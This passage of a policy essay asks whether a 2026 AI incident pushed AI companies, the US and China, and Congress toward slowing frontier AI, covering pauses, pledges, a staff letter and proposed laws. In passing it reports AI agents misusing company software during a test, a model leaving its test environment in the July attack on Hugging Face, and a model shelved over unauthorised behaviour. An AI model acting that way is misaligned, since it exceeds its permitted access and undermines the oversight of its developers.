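| 12 September | Anthropic promises access to outside evaluators, and OpenAI follows | One after the other | Some secrecy |
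| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Alone | Time |
| 26 September | The US and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Together | Nothing |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alone | A new product |
| 29 September | Several companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | Together | Very little |
| 19 November | The US and China pledge more cooperation on AI | Together | Nothing |
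| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Alone | At least six weeks |

Rivals acted alone whenever a step required much time or money, and the steps they took together required little of either. The historical cases followed a similar pattern.

#### The staff letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. By one count, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

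The reason the statement gives is that companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that progress may then become too fast for anyone to control. It does not mention Hugging Face. It appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so its organisers may well have started work on it before they heard of the attack.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. A public list of names does this well because each signatory can see who else signed, which the anonymous staff warnings of November did not allow. People can therefore create common knowledge of a worry without waiting for an accident, but the list did not create common knowledge of what each company would do about it, because the signatures did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

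#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already made the kind of commitment that might make a warning shot harder to dispute. Its safety policy says that if a model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Newton reports that safety experts thought the July attack met this description. OpenAI did not respond when he asked whether it agreed, though it told *Fortune* that it was carrying out a thorough review. The company later said it had stopped all training of the research model on 25 July. A rival looking for assurance would have learned more from a prompt public statement that the policy applied.

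In September OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

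The last decision contrasts with the one on 27 June, when OpenAI staff saw agents misusing company software during a test and let the test continue. In September, researchers at the company objected to a model's behaviour, and the company gave up a release. Both decisions rested on internal evidence. One explanation is that the July attack had made OpenAI's leaders more willing to act on it. The comparison is rough, because the people on call in June had less authority and information than those who decide on a release, and the later model may have behaved worse.

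#### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises his plan. Outside evaluators would first get offices, badges, laptops and almost the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did. Leading companies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with rivals such as China. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to get, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself the hardest.

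Altman agreed within hours that frontier AI development needed pacing and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres. The same day, Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares that year because of safety concerns.

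Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. None wants to slow down, he says, without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Strictly speaking, this is an assurance game. If the companies mean what they say, premise 1 is true. But each company gains when a rival holds back, so each has a reason to praise restraint whether or not it plans to slow down itself.

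OpenAI matched only the promise of evaluators. Evaluators would not slow anyone down by themselves, but they could report incidents that a company might prefer to hide. For rivals to rely on each other, evaluators would also have to tell them whether a promised pause was happening.

#### Releases went on

The companies continued to release models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up an improvement on a model that customers could already use. Anthropic updated its most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, in the months before its delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The September accord with Trump, in which the companies agreed to police themselves, did not prevent these releases. On 30 November, Amodei asked for much more, including mandatory outside tests and risk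 assessments of models that a company uses only internally.

#### Washington and Beijing

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the American and Chinese governments ended a three-day summit in Washington in September by agreeing to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduling AI talks for November. Like the convention that followed Chernobyl, such a channel does not weaken either side's competitive position. On the same day, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it led China by at least a year and did not want to share what it had.

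Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November and met Xi Jinping again the next day. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports an unusually warm welcome but no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI. Xi said they should guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the state-owned Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

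Neither summit limited what either country may train. Trump openly rejected a slowdown. China's leaders talked about human control but did not publicly offer to slow their own companies, and they had little reason to while they thought they were behind. Three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, as saying farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

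#### Congress

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. In early December, Congress was still discussing what a safety law should contain. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections and growing public concern had made such a law more likely.

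Lawmakers were closest to acting on chips. They were negotiating over whether to add tighter export restrictions, which Amodei supports, to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. The restrictions would slow China rather than the United States. They might make American restraint easier by protecting the American lead, but Beijing is more likely to see them as a competitive move.

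### Would the companies have done this anyway?

Several things besides the attack changed in the second half of 2026, and some of them could have led to the same steps.

AI was improving faster, partly because companies were using it to build its successors. Amodei named this as his first concern in September, and an independent estimate later supported him. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated in November that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This acceleration would have alarmed people even if no agent had left its test environment, and it explains the staff letter better than the Hugging Face attack does.

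In September, between the attack and the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, echoed the warning. ABC News places the executives' agreement directly after Coxon's resignation. Coxon made this staff judgement public himself, so it had an author, a date and a simple message. Although nothing had gone wrong, it reached people more like a warning shot than a test report.

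The midterm elections explain less, because they took place after OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's first essay, though executives could have seen public opinion turning. The elections matter more for the proposals of 30 November, because a company that expects a law has good reason to help write it.

Stock listings could encourage or discourage restraint. Martin thought that investors would discourage it, and AI shares did fall in the days after the September essay. But shares in Anthropic, which had listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Other news may have helped, since a broker recommended the shares that day and a major stock index added them. Albergotti suggests that slowing down may suit the companies, because each more capable model costs far more to build than the last and investors want to see a route to profit. On that view, some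 of the apparent restraint is an effort to save money. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would sell fewer chips if training slowed, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

Martin puts the attack first among the causes of the change in public opinion. He also lists an Anthropic report on attempts to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons, and the growing number of people who have seen for themselves what AI can do. The attack clearly led OpenAI to stop work on the model responsible, and it probably led the other companies to make their disclosures sooner. It may also have made the September pauses and the incident channel easier to agree to. No evidence so far links it to a promise by one company to hold back if another does.

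### A delay that followed no incident

The clearest case of restraint at Anthropic seems to count against the argument for warning shots. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that he said the delay was not prompted by a security or safety incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic delayed because it had raised the standards it had to meet before training. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

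Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. The actual loss is somewhat smaller because Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, according to UA.News. It could also grow, because Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

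If his account is right, a laboratory can hold back on its own judgement, without a public failure to push it. Anthropic had done something similar in April, three months before the Hugging Face attack, when it kept Mythos Preview from general release because of what its own tests had shown. The April decision is better evidence, because by November the industry had been through four months of public incidents, OpenAI had already paused at some cost, and Axios had just reported that staff at both companies were afraid of their unreleased models. An executive can truthfully say that no incident caused a decision, even if that decision would have been much harder to defend to investors before July.

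Amodei also had an interest in saying this, because Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days and news that its new model had escaped would have alarmed investors. The statement may still be true, but outsiders cannot check it until evaluators with real access report on it.

The delay also shows the limits of restraint that depends on one company's judgement. Amodei did not make it conditional on what OpenAI, Google or Meta did, so it gave them time to catch up and no reason to wait. He argued that only a law could make everyone comply. He asked Congress to let regulators block dangerous models, and to bar companies from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, which suggests that it might wait longer if its rivals had to do the same.

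Hours later Altman and Brockman published a proposal for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and it promised to publish its own figures even though competitors could use them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that did not comply. OpenAI calculates its figures with its own code, so nobody else can verify them.

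OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. By then its rivals had all seen the July attack, had admitted to failures of their own and had mostly said in public that they wanted to slow down, but OpenAI still could not tell what they were doing. Antitrust law may also prohibit competitors from agreeing to slow down. According to UA.News, OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, though Altman had said in September that the company did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.
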